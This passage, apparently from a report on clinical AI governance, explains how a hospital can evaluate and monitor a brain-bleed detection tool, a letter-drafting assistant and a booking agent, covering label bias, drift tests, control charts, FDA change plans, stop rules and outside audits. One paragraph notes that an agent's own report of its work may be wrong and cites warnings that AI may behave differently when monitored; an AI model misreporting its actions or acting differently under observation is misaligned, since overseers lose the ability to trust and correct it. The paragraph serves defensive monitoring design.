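*Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a commercial tool on 48,208 scans, using labels that a language model assigned to the radiology reports. The tool's sensitivity was 81.5 per cent, compared with 93.6 per cent in its FDA clearance. On 100 reports that radiologists had also labelled, the language model had a sensitivity of 96 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent.

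Label errors alone could explain the gap, though the tool may really have performed worse than in its clearance. If the labels had a specificity of 99 per cent across all the scans, and their errors were independent of the tool's, the correction above would put the tool's true sensitivity at about 95 per cent. At 97 per cent specificity, it would give a sensitivity above 100 per cent, which is impossible, so either the labels were better than the small test suggested or the errors were not independent. A hospital that gets a disappointing result from report labels should reread some of the supposed misses before concluding that the tool is at fault.

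### Radiologists who have seen the flags

Radiologists' reports may not be an independent check on the tool if the radiologists see its output before writing them. Suppose the tool flags 92 of 100 bleeds. The radiologists report all 92 but overlook three of the other eight because the tool didn't flag them. The reports then mention 97 bleeds, so the tool's sensitivity appears to be 95 per cent rather than 92. If the radiologists overlooked all eight, it would appear to be 100 per cent. Radiologists may also report a bleed that isn't there because the tool flagged it, and the false alarm then counts as a correct result.

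Researchers call this incorporation bias, because the tool's output is part of the answer used to judge it. Flanders and colleagues acknowledge it in their study, where radiologists could see the tool's results as they dictated. Unlike random label errors, incorporation bias makes a tool look better than it is. The two effects can cancel out, so the labels may be unsound even when the performance figure is plausible.

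The hospital's trial offers a way round the problem. Radiologists see flags only in alternate weeks. If the tool keeps running silently in the other weeks, the reports from those weeks are independent of it. Reports on scans from the ageing scanner are also independent, because the tool always runs silently there. After the trial, the hospital can ask radiologists who cannot see the flags to reread a random sample of scans.

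### Logs of overrides

An override log shows how often users reject the tool's output. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends tracking disagreements between AI and people, and assessing how these disagreements affect patients. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, guidelines for ultrasound staff, recommends periodic audits of override patterns.

In the offline test, 90 of 182 flags were false alarms, so the hospital can expect the log to show that radiologists found no bleed on about half of the flagged scans. If that share fell to 30 per cent, the tool might have improved, more patients might have bleeds, or radiologists might be accepting false alarms. If it rose to 70 per cent, a scanner fault might be causing extra flags. The hospital cannot determine the cause from the log alone, but it can use the log to choose which scans to reread.

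Asking radiologists to confirm or reject every flag may not work. Flanders and colleagues report that such requests often meet resistance. Workshop participants told NIST that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. It's easier to compare flags with finished reports automatically and ask for a reason only in a few cases. For the letter assistant, the hospital can compare each draft with the letter the clinician sent.

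### Input drift and loss of accuracy

Input drift is a change over time in the data that reach a system. A hospital can test for it without knowing the true answers by comparing recent scans with those from a baseline period. It could track patients' ages, slice thickness, image brightness and the spread of the tool's scores separately for each scanner, because results can differ greatly between scanners. Rohren and colleagues found that the odds of a false alarm were about seven times as high on one manufacturer's scanners.

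One common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is the share of baseline scans in each category, q is the share of recent scans, and m is the average of the two, then:

divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The result is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Even a large change can produce a small number. If the share of scans that the tool flags rose from 18 to 30 per cent, the divergence would be only about 0.014. The hospital therefore has to learn from its own past weeks how much variation is normal.

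Venugopal and colleagues illustrate the method with scans from one scanner. After a software update in week six, the divergence crossed the alert threshold in week seven. Staff paused the AI tool while they corrected a fault in how the images were prepared, and the divergence returned to normal in week ten. The measure gave an early warning before the correct answers for the scans were needed.

But input drift does not necessarily reduce accuracy. If the emergency department began scanning many more young people after minor falls, the average patient age would drop and a drift test would raise an alert, even though the tool might read those scans just as well as before.

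Accuracy can also fall without any drift that the test can detect. In the study of 48,208 scans, Chavoshi and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 95.9 per cent for bleeds over 10 mm and 75.2 per cent for small ones. If the share of large bleeds at a hospital with similar results fell from a half to a quarter, overall sensitivity would fall from about 86 to 80 per cent. If one scan in ten showed a bleed, this change would affect 2.5 per cent of all scans and hardly alter the average image. Accuracy can fall even when the scans have not changed, for example if radiologists start to count tiny traces of old blood as bleeds.

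The number of flags is also a poor guide to missed bleeds. In two weeks, the tool should flag about 51 of 280 scans, but chance alone could easily produce 40 to 60 flags. If sensitivity fell from 92 to 82 per cent, the expected number would drop only to 48. Drift tests help the hospital decide when to investigate, but it still needs labels to measure accuracy.

### How long a fall takes to detect

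Suppose the hospital wants to know if the tool's sensitivity falls from 92 to 82 per cent. It will accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. The number of true bleeds it needs is approximately:

n = [1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.84 × √(0.82 × 0.18)]² ÷ (0.92 − 0.82)² ≈ 60

Here 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5 per cent test and 0.84 to a power of 80 per cent. A hospital with 20 bleeds a month would need three months to detect the fall. The hospital in the example has about 60 a month and would need one month. Its ageing scanner accounts for only 12 of the 60, so a fall confined to that scanner would take five months to detect. Detecting a smaller fall, from 92 to 87 per cent, would take about 213 bleeds, or nearly eleven months at 20 a month.

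The hospital could raise an alarm if the tool misses nine or more of 60 bleeds. A tool that still has a sensitivity of 92 per cent would miss that many about 5 per cent of the time. If the hospital repeats the test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 45 per cent. Staff who investigate several false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

A control chart reduces this problem by setting a stricter limit. Staff plot the number of misses each month and investigate when it is more than three standard deviations above the average. With 60 bleeds a month and a normal miss rate of 8 per cent, the average is 4.8 and the standard deviation is 2.1, so the limit is 11.1 and the alarm sounds at 12 misses. The stricter limit also delays detection:

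| Monthly alarm rule for 60 bleeds | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Average time to detect a fall to 82% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more missed | 45% | 1.3 months |
| 12 or more missed | 3% | 2.5 months |

The hospital could use both limits. Nine misses would prompt a radiologist to reread the missed scans, and 12 would prompt a formal review. Charting more scanners or patient groups separately increases the chance of a false alarm.

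A sequential test lets the hospital check the tool's performance after every bleed instead of waiting for the end of the month. It keeps a running score of how many times more likely the results are if sensitivity is 82 per cent than if it is 92 per cent. The score starts at 1. Each missed bleed multiplies it by 0.18 ÷ 0.08 = 2.25, and each flagged bleed multiplies it by 0.82 ÷ 0.92 = 0.89. The hospital raises an alarm if the score reaches 20, which would happen if the tool missed five of the first 14 bleeds. If sensitivity stays at 92 per cent, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often staff check it.

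This test is slow to detect a fall in performance after a long good period. After 100 bleeds with eight misses, the score is about 0.017, so it has to climb far before it signals a problem. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The chart will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing has changed, so the hospital should simulate results from an unchanged tool and choose a threshold that gives a tolerable number of false alarms.

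All these methods assume that staff know which scans show a bleed. If the labels come from reports, the hospital has to calculate the normal miss rate from the same kind of labels.

### Letters and agents

For the letter assistant, clinicians have to grade a sample of drafts against the patients' records. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, Pines and colleagues, 2026) covers similar tools, which draft clinical notes from recorded conversations, and its measures include the rates of hallucinations and omissions. It also points out that a bad note can have different causes, such as a weak model, a screen that makes errors hard to spot, or poor sound in the consulting room. The framework is conceptual, and one author works for a supplier of such tools, but recording the likely cause of each error would help the hospital choose a remedy.

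The sample has to be large enough to catch rare errors. If 1 per cent of drafts contain a serious error, more than half of random samples of 60 will contain none. As in the test before deployment, the hospital needs about 300 drafts to be reasonably sure of finding one. At four minutes each, 300 checks take 20 hours a month, so the hospital may want to combine methods. A program can check the doses and dates in every draft, while clinicians grade every draft it flags and a smaller random sample of the rest.

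Graders should look at both the draft and the letter the patient received. If drafts get worse but the letters stay accurate, clinicians are catching the errors, though this probably takes them more time. If the drafts are as good as before but more errors reach patients, the clinicians' checking has weakened. The hospital can also run a fixed set of invented cases through the assistant every month. Because the cases stay the same, a sudden change in those drafts would suggest that the assistant has changed.

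If the assistant starts booking appointments, the hospital has to review the assistant's actions as well as its writing. Each night, a program could compare the bookings the assistant reported with those in the appointment book and list any other changes it made. A clerk could then review every cancellation, every refused attempt to open a record and a random sample of ordinary bookings. Reviewing only complaints would miss patients who do not know they should have had an appointment.

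The logs should come from the booking and records systems, because an agent's own account of its work may be wrong. Rao and colleagues describe how hard it can be to combine logs from systems that run on different infrastructure. They also cite warnings that an AI system might behave differently when it detects monitoring. The hospital can reduce both problems by giving each agent its own user account, so that its actions appear under the same name in every system, and by logging all its work in the same way instead of only during inspections.

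### Who monitors, and how often

Participants in the NIST workshops repeatedly asked who should do the monitoring and who should act on the findings. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that each department name one responsible person, who reports regularly to the clinical director and works with specialists in fields such as medical physics and IT. The supplier should provide figures on processing times and failures, but the hospital should not leave judging accuracy to the supplier or to the doctor who championed the tool.

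One workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The answer depends on how quickly a problem could harm patients and how quickly useful data accumulate. A failed link can delay scans within minutes, while a monthly count of missed bleeds is barely large enough to interpret. The hospital could use the following schedule:

| Check | Frequency | Who looks first |
|---|---|---|
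| Missing or late results | Continuous, with automatic alerts | Imaging IT |
| Number of flags, scanner settings and patient mix | Weekly | Medical physics |
| Bleeds in reports that the tool did not flag | Monthly | A radiologist who did not request the tool |
| Random sample of scans reread without flags | Every three months | Two radiologists |
| Drafted letters | Weekly | A clinician from another clinic |
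| Agent's bookings and cancellations | Daily | The booking team |

Coombs and colleagues expect most of the staff time to be needed when a tool goes live and when a scanner or the software changes, so the hospital should plan extra checks for those times. A small hospital may learn more from a registry than from its own few cases. The listed fees for Assess-AI, an ACR registry, run from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the numbers of imaging locations and radiologists, plus $500 for organisations new to the ACR's registries. The registry can't replace local checks, because a national comparison would not reveal a fault that affects every site equally.

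### Privacy limits

Monitoring requires access to data that patients and staff may expect to stay private. Rao and colleagues report that activity logs may contain personal data that an organisation cannot legally share without consent. Removing names may not be enough, because the time and details of an action can sometimes identify a person.

The hospital can do most of the monitoring without sending patient records elsewhere. Flanders and colleagues ran eight of their nine language models locally, and a committee that reviews monthly results needs only counts, without patient names. Staff can preview data before submitting it to Assess-AI, and the hospital remains responsible for removing identifying details. The hospital keeps the key that links a discordant case to a patient, so only its own staff can open the record. These limits also make some questions harder to answer. For example,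 if one hospital misses a bleed and the patient then goes to another, the hospitals might not connect the two scans.

Override logs raise a similar problem for staff because they can show how often each radiologist disagreed with the tool. If managers used the logs to rank individuals, radiologists might accept flags they doubted to avoid standing out, and the logs would become less useful for monitoring. The hospital could report overrides by team and let only a case's reviewer see who read the scan.

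## Monitoring design changes and renewing earlier evidence

A count of missed bleeds takes weeks to reveal a fall in performance, and it doesn't identify the cause. Design monitoring tracks changes to the configured system, such as the supplier replacing the model, so staff can retest as soon as one happens.

### Recording what the hospital approved

The hospital can only recognise a change if it has an exact record of the configuration that the medical director approved. For its two systems, the record could contain:

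| Part | Brain-bleed tool | Letter assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.1 | The supplier's model name and dated version |
| Settings or prompt | Alert setting | Full text of the prompt |
| Tools | None | None; later perhaps the appointment book |
| Data sources | Two scanners and their protocols | The parts of the patient record it can read |
| Filters | Rules that reject poor images and children's scans | Program that checks doses and dates |
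| Permissions | Can reorder the reading list | Can save drafts but not send them |
| Workflow | A radiologist reads every scan; a timer moves up any scan that has waited 40 minutes | A clinician compares each draft with the record and signs |

Staff should store the prompt word for word. If they recorded only that the assistant uses "the standard prompt", nobody could use that note a year later to find out which line a colleague had deleted. Srivastava also counts the monitoring settings as part of the configuration. If someone raised the monthly alarm limit from 12 missed bleeds to 15, the resulting drop in alarms would look like better performance.

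The record should also list the design's assumptions, as bank validators do when they examine conceptual soundness, and name someone to check each one. The brain-bleed tool is useful only if a radiologist is free to act on its flags. If the hospital cut its night cover from two radiologists to one, flagged scans would wait longer even though the tool worked as before. No software log would show this, so somebody has to check the rota.

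### Detecting changes, including silent ones

Changes inside the hospital are the easiest to control. The hospital can let only a few people edit prompts, widen permissions or alter scanner protocols, and require an entry in the record before each change. The contract can require the supplier to give 30 days' notice of its own changes and to specify in release notes whether the model, the image preparation or only the screens will change.

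A supplier may still change something without notice, especially in a cloud service that it runs itself. If the software is on the hospital's own server, IT staff can check for changes every night by calculating each file's fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever the file's contents do. In a cloud service, they may see only a version number, which can stay the same when the supplier changes the software.

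The hospital can then check for changes in the tool's behaviour by running the same 60 archived scans through it every night. An image model with no random element should give each scan the same score every time, so any difference is a reason to call the supplier. Comparing only the flags is less sensitive. If an update changed the flag on 5 per cent of scans, the chance of seeing at least one changed flag would be about 95 per cent with a set of 60 scans, but only 64 per cent with a set of 20.

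The letter assistant's drafts vary even when nothing has changed, so the hospital has to compare error rates. If its fixed cases normally produce about ten drafts in 200 that omit the follow-up plan, chance alone would hardly ever produce 24. Staff should run these cases both day and night, and from an ordinary user's account, because Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can route requests differently for some users or at some times of day.

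### Choosing a response

The hospital can agree in advance how to respond to each type of change:

| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier corrects a spelling mistake on a help screen | None, apart from a note in the record | The flags stay the same |
| IT updates the reading-list software | Targeted retest of the link and the timer | The model's accuracy does not depend on this software |
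| The hospital lowers the alert setting | Targeted retest of missed bleeds and false alarms on archived scans | Both rates will change |
| The hospital replaces a scanner | Targeted retest on the new scanner, with its flags off meanwhile | Results can differ between scanners |
| The supplier retrains the model | Full evaluation, except for evidence that does not depend on the model | The tool may now miss different bleeds |
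| The outpatient clinic wants the tool | Full evaluation | The patients are different |
| The letter assistant gains permission to book appointments | Full evaluation | Its errors can now change the appointment book |
| The nightly scans get new scores and nobody knows why | Suspension until someone finds the cause | The hospital no longer knows what it is using |
| The timer fails | Suspension of the flags | A scan with a missed bleed could wait too long |

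Someone other than the person who wants the change should classify it. If the release notes are too vague to classify an update, the safest course is to treat it as a new model.

### Updates that the FDA authorises in advance

Medical regulators also have to decide which changes need a fresh review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), US device regulation assumes that a product stays largely the same after the regulator has evaluated it, which does not suit AI that suppliers expect to keep improving. In 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to authorise predetermined change control plans, which spare suppliers a new application for each planned update. A supplier submits its plan when it applies to sell the product or to change it.

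The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in final form in August 2025. It is not binding. Like the FDA's edition of December 2024, it builds a plan from three parts. For the brain-bleed tool, they might look like this:

- The description of modifications says that the supplier will retrain the model so that it can also read scans from a new make of scanner.
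- The modification protocol says which data the supplier will use, how it will test the new model and what result it must achieve. It also says how the supplier will release the update and inform users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, such as better results on the new make but worse results on older ones.

In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends that a plan include only a few changes, each specific enough to test. The changes must stay within the product's intended use, so a supplier could not use a plan to turn a tool for sorting scans into one that makes diagnoses. If a retrained model fails the test in the plan, the supplier cannot release it under the plan and would probably need a new application. A supplier that departs from its plan can face legal action. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the 2025 edition also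 covers when a change still requires a new submission.

The idea is spreading to other countries. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) sets out common principles for medical software of all kinds in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), but it imposes no requirements and warns that some countries may not accept such plans. *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a September 2026 summary by the insurer Medmarc, reports that Australia has issued draft guidance and that the FDA's separate guidance for devices without AI is still a draft.

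The hospital can't expect a plan for every AI product. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate such devices, including how to monitor them after sale. Software for purely administrative work is not a medical device under US law. For a product like the letter assistant, the hospital will probably have to rely on its contract for notice of changes.

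Advance authorisation benefits patients, who may get a better model months earlier. But the regulator judges the supplier's test method before anyone has seen the new model's results. Those results also come from the supplier's test data, not from the hospital's ageing scanner, so the FDA's authorisation does not renew the hospital's own evidence. Advance authorisation may also increase the hospital's work, because suppliers that no longer have to apply for each update may release updates more often.

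Before signing a contract, the hospital can look for the planned changes and test methods in the product's public summary, where the FDA recommends that suppliers describe them. The labelling is less useful for this because IMDRF advises suppliers to include only changes they have already made. The hospital should also ask whether updates install automatically and whether it can postpone them.

Some plans allow a supplier to adapt a product to one hospital's patients. Two hospitals might then use the same product with different models, which would make comparisons between them in a national registry harder to interpret.

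### Evidence that expires and lists what it depends on

A hospital that repeated every test after every update would soon fall behind. Srivastava's R-BED method is meant to avoid this with an Evidence Validity Register, in which each record ties one piece of evidence to the exact configuration and conditions tested. The record also lists an owner for the evidence, a review date and, if needed, a later expiry date.

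Each record also lists the components on which the evidence depends and rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. The effect of a change follows from that rating and the size of the change:

| Size of change | If the dependency is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
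| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support an existing approval until a stated deadline, but not any expansion of the use. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported returns to "unresolved", and whoever approved the system must review the approval if it relied on that evidence. A change to a component doesn't affect a record that doesn't list it as a dependency. But if a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch leads to a retest, so that teams gain nothing by leaving the list blank.

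An approval can't outlast the evidence it relies on. Srivastava suggests a limit of 90 days when the possible harm is serious and monitoring might be too slow to prevent it, and up to a year for low-risk uses. The 90-day limit probably suits the brain-bleed tool, because a fall in its sensitivity takes more than a month to detect. The medical director can renew the approval without repeating all the tests, by confirming that the evidence has not expired and that nothing it depends on has changed.

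The table does not cover small changes that add up. Ten patches that each lowered sensitivity by one percentage point would reduce it from 92 to 82 per cent, though no single patch would cause alarm. Srivastava lets each organisation set its own limit on accumulated changes, and IMDRF wants suppliers to monitor their cumulative effect. The hospital could treat every fifth patch as a minor change and always compare results with the original test rather than the previous version.

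Like the rest of R-BED, the register is untested, and Srivastava says the burden of keeping such records at scale is unknown. The ratings also depend on judgement. If the radiology department called the model "peripheral" to its accuracy test, even retraining the model would lead only to a review, so an assessor should read the list of dependencies before the results.

### Updating the brain-bleed tool

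Suppose the limited trial of the brain-bleed tool went well. In the extra test on the ageing scanner, the tool found 45 of 50 bleeds, which brought its total on that scanner to 63 of 70, enough to pass. The medical director then approved routine use of version 4.1 on both scanners. The supplier now announces version 4.2, which has a retrained model. Retraining counts as a major change.

| Evidence for version 4.1 | Dependency on the model | Effect of version 4.2 |
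|---|---|---|
| Found 137 of 150 archived bleeds | Critical | Invalid |
| Wrongly flagged 90 of 900 other scans | Critical | Invalid |
| Returned 277 of 280 results within five minutes | Relevant | Retest |
| Shortened waits for scans with a bleed in the trial | Relevant | Retest |
| Staff completed their training | Peripheral | Review |
| The timer moved up all 60 dummy scans | None | No effect |

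Version 4.1 stays in use while the hospital tests 4.2. The test takes much less work than the first evaluation because the two radiologists' reference answers depend on the scans, not the tool. The hospital can therefore run 4.2 on the same 1,050 archived scans without having them read again. It should also add some recent scans in case patients or scanner settings have changed.

Version 4.2 finds 138 of the 150 bleeds, one more than version 4.1, and raises no more false alarms. On the newer scanner it finds 79 of 80 bleeds, up from 74, but on the ageing one it finds 59 of 70, down from 63. The 95 per cent interval for the detection rate on the ageing scanner runs from about 74 to 91 per cent, so version 4.2 fails the hospital's criterion there, which requires the lower end to be above 80 per cent.

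If the supplier lets it run both versions, the hospital can use 4.2 on the newer scanner and keep 4.1 on the ageing one. Otherwise it must either keep 4.1 everywhere or use 4.2 with the ageing scanner's flags switched off. Either way, two weeks of silent running would show whether 4.2 still returns results in time.

### How the layers depend on one another

The update affected only part of the evidence because the hospital knew what each result depended on. The three layers depend on one another in a similar way.

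Usage guidance limits what the evaluation has to cover. Under the hospital's rule, nobody may treat a missing flag as a sign that there is no bleed, so its evaluation did not test the tool for that purpose. If doctors start sending patients home because a scan has no flag, the evaluation provides no evidence on whether this is safe.

The evaluation supplies the baseline and thresholds for monitoring, so an error in the evaluation can look like a fault in the tool. The lower monthly alarm, at nine missed bleeds out of 60, is based on a normal miss rate of 8 per cent. If the offline test underestimated that rate by chance and the true rate is 12 per cent, the alarm will sound in about 29 per cent of months instead of 5 per cent, even though nothing has changed.

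Monitoring and incident reports can also prompt a new evaluation and a change to the guidance. If the monthly review finds that the tool missed three bleeds in patients with metal clips from earlier surgery, the hospital should add such scans to its test set and tell radiologists not to rely on the tool for these patients. Under R-BED's procedure for failures, a team has to discover, reproduce, contain and fix the failure, verify the fix, and then change at least one part of the evaluation before it can record that it has learned from the failure.

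### Four ways to examine the wrong thing

Each layer can work well while the hospital as a whole remains at risk. In their January 2026 paper on auditing frontier AI companies, Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error, which is the mistake of judging the whole by one part. Their examples involve developers, but deployers can make the same mistakes.

**Portfolio blindness** means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. A developer may have a well-controlled public product and an internal tool with much broader permissions. The hospital could have extensive documentation on its approved brain-bleed tool while a research team runs a second copy at a lower alert setting and shows the results to doctors. Better evaluation of the approved copy would not reveal the second one, but an inventory of uses might.

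**Configuration drift** occurs when the system in use no longer matches the one the assessor examined, even if the model is the same. Brundage and colleagues mention that relaxed filters, new tools and different routing between models can matter. The hospital's configuration record and nightly scans address this problem, provided staff compare the record with the live system rather than a test copy.

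**Safety that does not compose** means that safe components can form an unsafe system. Suppose the hospital adds two more tools to its reading list, one for strokes and one for skull fractures. Each of the three tools flags 18 per cent of head scans and works well alone. If their flags are independent, 45 per cent of scans will have at least one flag, and a patient with a bleed may wait behind many other flagged patients. The hospital would have to test the tools together. Conversely, strong controls can make a system with a worrying model fairly safe.

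**Mismatched security boundaries** arise when an organisation protects one way into a system and neglects another. A developer may secure its public service but leave the model files exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research stolen. The hospital might protect the tool itself but overlook the supplier's remote maintenance account, which can change the alert setting. An intruder who could also edit the monitoring database could hide the change.

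### Do more layers mean more safety?

Suppose evaluation and monitoring each miss 20 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 per cent. Out of 100 faults, evaluation finds 80 before patients are affected, monitoring finds another 16 later, and four go undetected.

Now suppose that ten of the 100 faults are invisible to both layers, while each still misses 20 in all. Each layer then misses ten of the remaining 90, or one in nine. If those misses are independent, both layers miss 90 × 1/9 × 1/9, or about one fault, in addition to the ten in the blind spot. About 11 faults escape, nearly three times as many as before. In general, if each layer misses a share m and a share s is hidden from both:

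share missed by both = s + (m − s)² ÷ (1 − s)

The hospital may well have such a blind spot, because radiologists supplied the reference answers for the offline test and also write the reports used for monitoring. If they tend to overlook the same tiny bleeds as the tool, neither the test nor the monitoring will reveal those misses. The letter assistant could have a similar problem if the same language model graded its drafts before and after deployment.

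A third check helps much less if it has the same blind spot:

| Checks | Faults that escape |
|---|---|
| Evaluation alone | 20% |
| Evaluation and monitoring, with independent misses | 4% |
| Evaluation and monitoring, with a shared blind spot | 11% |
| The same two, plus a third check that misses 20% and has the same blind spot | 10% |
| The same two, plus an independent check that misses 50% | 6% |

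A mediocre check that works differently from the existing ones can therefore be more useful than another good check of the same kind. For the brain-bleed tool, the hospital could look at discharge diagnoses or ask a neighbouring hospital to reread some scans. For the letters, it could follow up patients' complaints.

To check for blind spots, the hospital can plant 50 known faults in a test copy and count how many escape both layers. It usually can't measure a blind spot directly because it doesn't know which faults it has overlooked. If the layers fail independently, about two faults should escape both. Six would suggest a shared weakness, though such small counts are only a rough guide. Srivastava advises treating two safeguards as possibly connected unless a test has shown otherwise.

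Extra layers can also make people less careful. If evaluators relaxed because monitoring would catch their mistakes, and monitoring staff relaxed because the tool had passed its evaluation, each group might miss 40 per cent of faults. Together they would then miss 16 per cent even if their errors were independent, which is hardly better than one careful layer. More layers usually catch more faults, but the number of layers is a poor guide to how many faults they catch.

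### Stop rules and who may use them

A stop rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which the hospital suspends or withdraws a system. Without one, staff have to argue about the seriousness of a problem while it continues. Srivastava suggests default responses that the hospital could adapt:

- If a serious harm occurs, stop the system until someone has reviewed the case.
- If a safeguard fails a test, refer the decision to a higher authority, or stop at once if nothing else prevents the harm.
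- If several near misses have the same cause, fix it and have someone independent retest the system.
- If reviewers can't keep up with the alerts, refer the problem upwards, because nobody is monitoring an alert that nobody reads.

A stop rule helps only if someone can apply it in time. The chance of containing a failure is:

chance of noticing it × chance of acting in time × chance that the action works

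Suppose monitoring detects 90 per cent of failures and switching off the flags works 95 per cent of the time. Only the head of radiology, who is at work for 40 of the week's 168 hours, may switch them off. If failures are equally likely at any hour and need a response within the hour, the hospital will contain about 20 per cent of them (0.90 × 0.24 × 0.95). If any radiologist on duty may switch off the flags, and does so in time in 90 per cent of cases, the figure rises to 77 per cent.

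The hospital should therefore let any radiologist on duty, and the imaging IT staff, switch off the flags without asking permission. An unnecessary stop does little harm here, because radiologists still read every scan and just go back to the old order. Stopping could be more dangerous in a department whose staff no longer remember how to work without the system. That department needs regular practice, and perhaps a rule that two people must agree before a shutdown.

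### Rolling back to an earlier version

Instead of stopping entirely, the hospital may be able to return to the previous version, but only if the supplier still supports that version and the hospital has kept its settings. The hospital should try the rollback once before it needs it.

Rolling back to the old version may be unsafe, because its evidence may have expired or the new version may have closed a security hole that a rollback would reopen. If IT has since updated the reading-list software, nobody has tested version 4.1 with it. In R-BED, every fix counts as a new claim that needs its own evidence, and a rollback should count as one too. A quick run of the 60 nightly scans and a check of the link and the timer would at least show whether the old version behaves as it used to.

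A rollback also does not correct letters already sent. If a faulty version of the letter assistant ran for ten days in a clinic that sends 120 letters a day, staff would have to recheck 1,200 letters, which would take 80 hours at four minutes each. To identify those letters, the hospital needs to record which version produced each one.

Srivastava sorts agents' actions by how easily someone can reverse them, from those with no outside effect to those nobody can undo. A program could automatically restore a changed appointment if nobody had yet relied on it, but restoring it after the patient has missed a scan will not recover the lost time. The booking agent should therefore need a person's approval before it cancels anything urgent.

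Restarting should be harder than stopping. The medical director, who gave the original approval, should review what went wrong and the results of the retest before deciding whether to switch the flags back on. The doctor who championed the tool can give evidence but should not make the decision.

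## Obtaining and reading an outside assessment

So far the hospital's own staff have produced and judged most of the evidence about the brain-bleed tool. An outside assessor is worth paying for when those staff have a stake in the result, lack the expertise to assess the tool or may all miss the same problem. An outside assessor also helps when someone outside the hospital has to rely on the conclusion.

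The hospital's most practical reason to get an outside assessment is that its own radiologists supply the answers for both testing and monitoring, so both could miss the same bleeds. A neuroradiologist from another hospital could check for missed bleeds by rereading 100 unflagged scans, which would take five hours at three minutes each. A consultancy that only read the hospital's policies would probably charge more and could not find any.

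However, outsiders know less about the work. One expert told Kim and colleagues that no organisation the expert had worked with would submit to third-party assurance, because internal teams often know both the business and the system better. The hospital can do without an outside assessment for a low-risk use, such as summarising public reports.

### Certificates, tests and opinions

Outside assessors offer three main kinds of result:

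| | Certification of an organisation | Test of a product | Assurance opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How the organisation manages its AI | How one version performs | Whether a stated claim is correct |
| Result | A certificate for a fixed period | Measurements | A written conclusion |
| Example | An ISO/IEC 42001 or Joint Commission certificate | A laboratory finds that version 4.1 flags 270 of 300 bleeds | An assessor confirms the hospital's monthly count of missed bleeds |
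| Still unknown | Whether any particular tool works | Whether it works as well on the hospital's own scanners | Whether the confirmed figures are good enough |

An assurance opinion can be favourable even when the reported results are poor. If the hospital correctly reports that the tool missed 20 of 60 bleeds last month, an assessor can confirm the figure without reservation, but the board still has to decide what to do about the tool.

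The value of a certificate also depends on who issued it. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, checks the organisations that issue certificates and has been developing accreditation for those that certify to ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer can ask whether the certifier is accredited for that standard.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The IAASB standard on assurance engagements defines two strengths of assurance opinion that accountants give. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states the conclusion positively. For the hospital, the conclusion might be, "In our opinion, the monthly figures for missed bleeds are correct in all material respects." An error is material if it could change a reader's decision.

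For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and states the conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the figures are materially wrong."

Suppose 10 per cent of the hospital's records of missed bleeds are wrong. An assessor who checks five records at random has a 59 per cent chance of finding no error (0.9⁵), and could then truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention. If the assessor checks 60 records, the chance of finding no error falls to 0.2 per cent. The statement would read the same in both cases, so a reader needs the description of the work to judge how much assurance it gives.

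Reasonable assurance is not a guarantee either. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit rules out fraud but auditors see their task as more modest.

An accountant who finds a material problem in one area can give a qualified conclusion, which usually contains the words "except for". An accountant who cannot get enough evidence may issue a disclaimer, which means that they decline to give any conclusion and the claim remains unsupported.

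### Commissioning an assessment

Suppose the hospital's board wants a medical physics group at a university to check whether it can trust the monthly count of missed bleeds. It would be better to ask whether the counts for January to June were correct for each scanner than whether the tool is safe, because the group could answer the second question in almost any way. The contract should also list what the group will not examine, such as the letter assistant.

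The board and the group then agree on the criteria before anyone looks at the data. For example, they might accept a monthly count that differs from the group's own by no more than one. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the questions, measures and success criteria in advance, but want assessors to choose their own methods and be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. The hospital could budget a few spare days for this extra work.

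The group will need access to the tool's logs, the radiologists' reports, the scans and the record of changes to the system. It should draw its own sample, because a department that picks the scans can leave out the awkward ones. It should also be able to speak to the night radiologists without their managers present. If the hospital refuses a request without good reason, the group should treat the refusal as a bad sign and report it, much as financial auditors do.

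To keep the assessment independent, nobody in the group should have helped set up the monitoring, and the board should ask whether the tool's supplier funds the group's research. For audits of AI companies, Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares directly in the company, and staff who move between the audit firm and the company to wait out a cooling-off period. They also want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on one client. In other fields, the threshold for concern is typically 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees coming from one client, though they acknowledge that this may be too strict for AI, where there are few clients.

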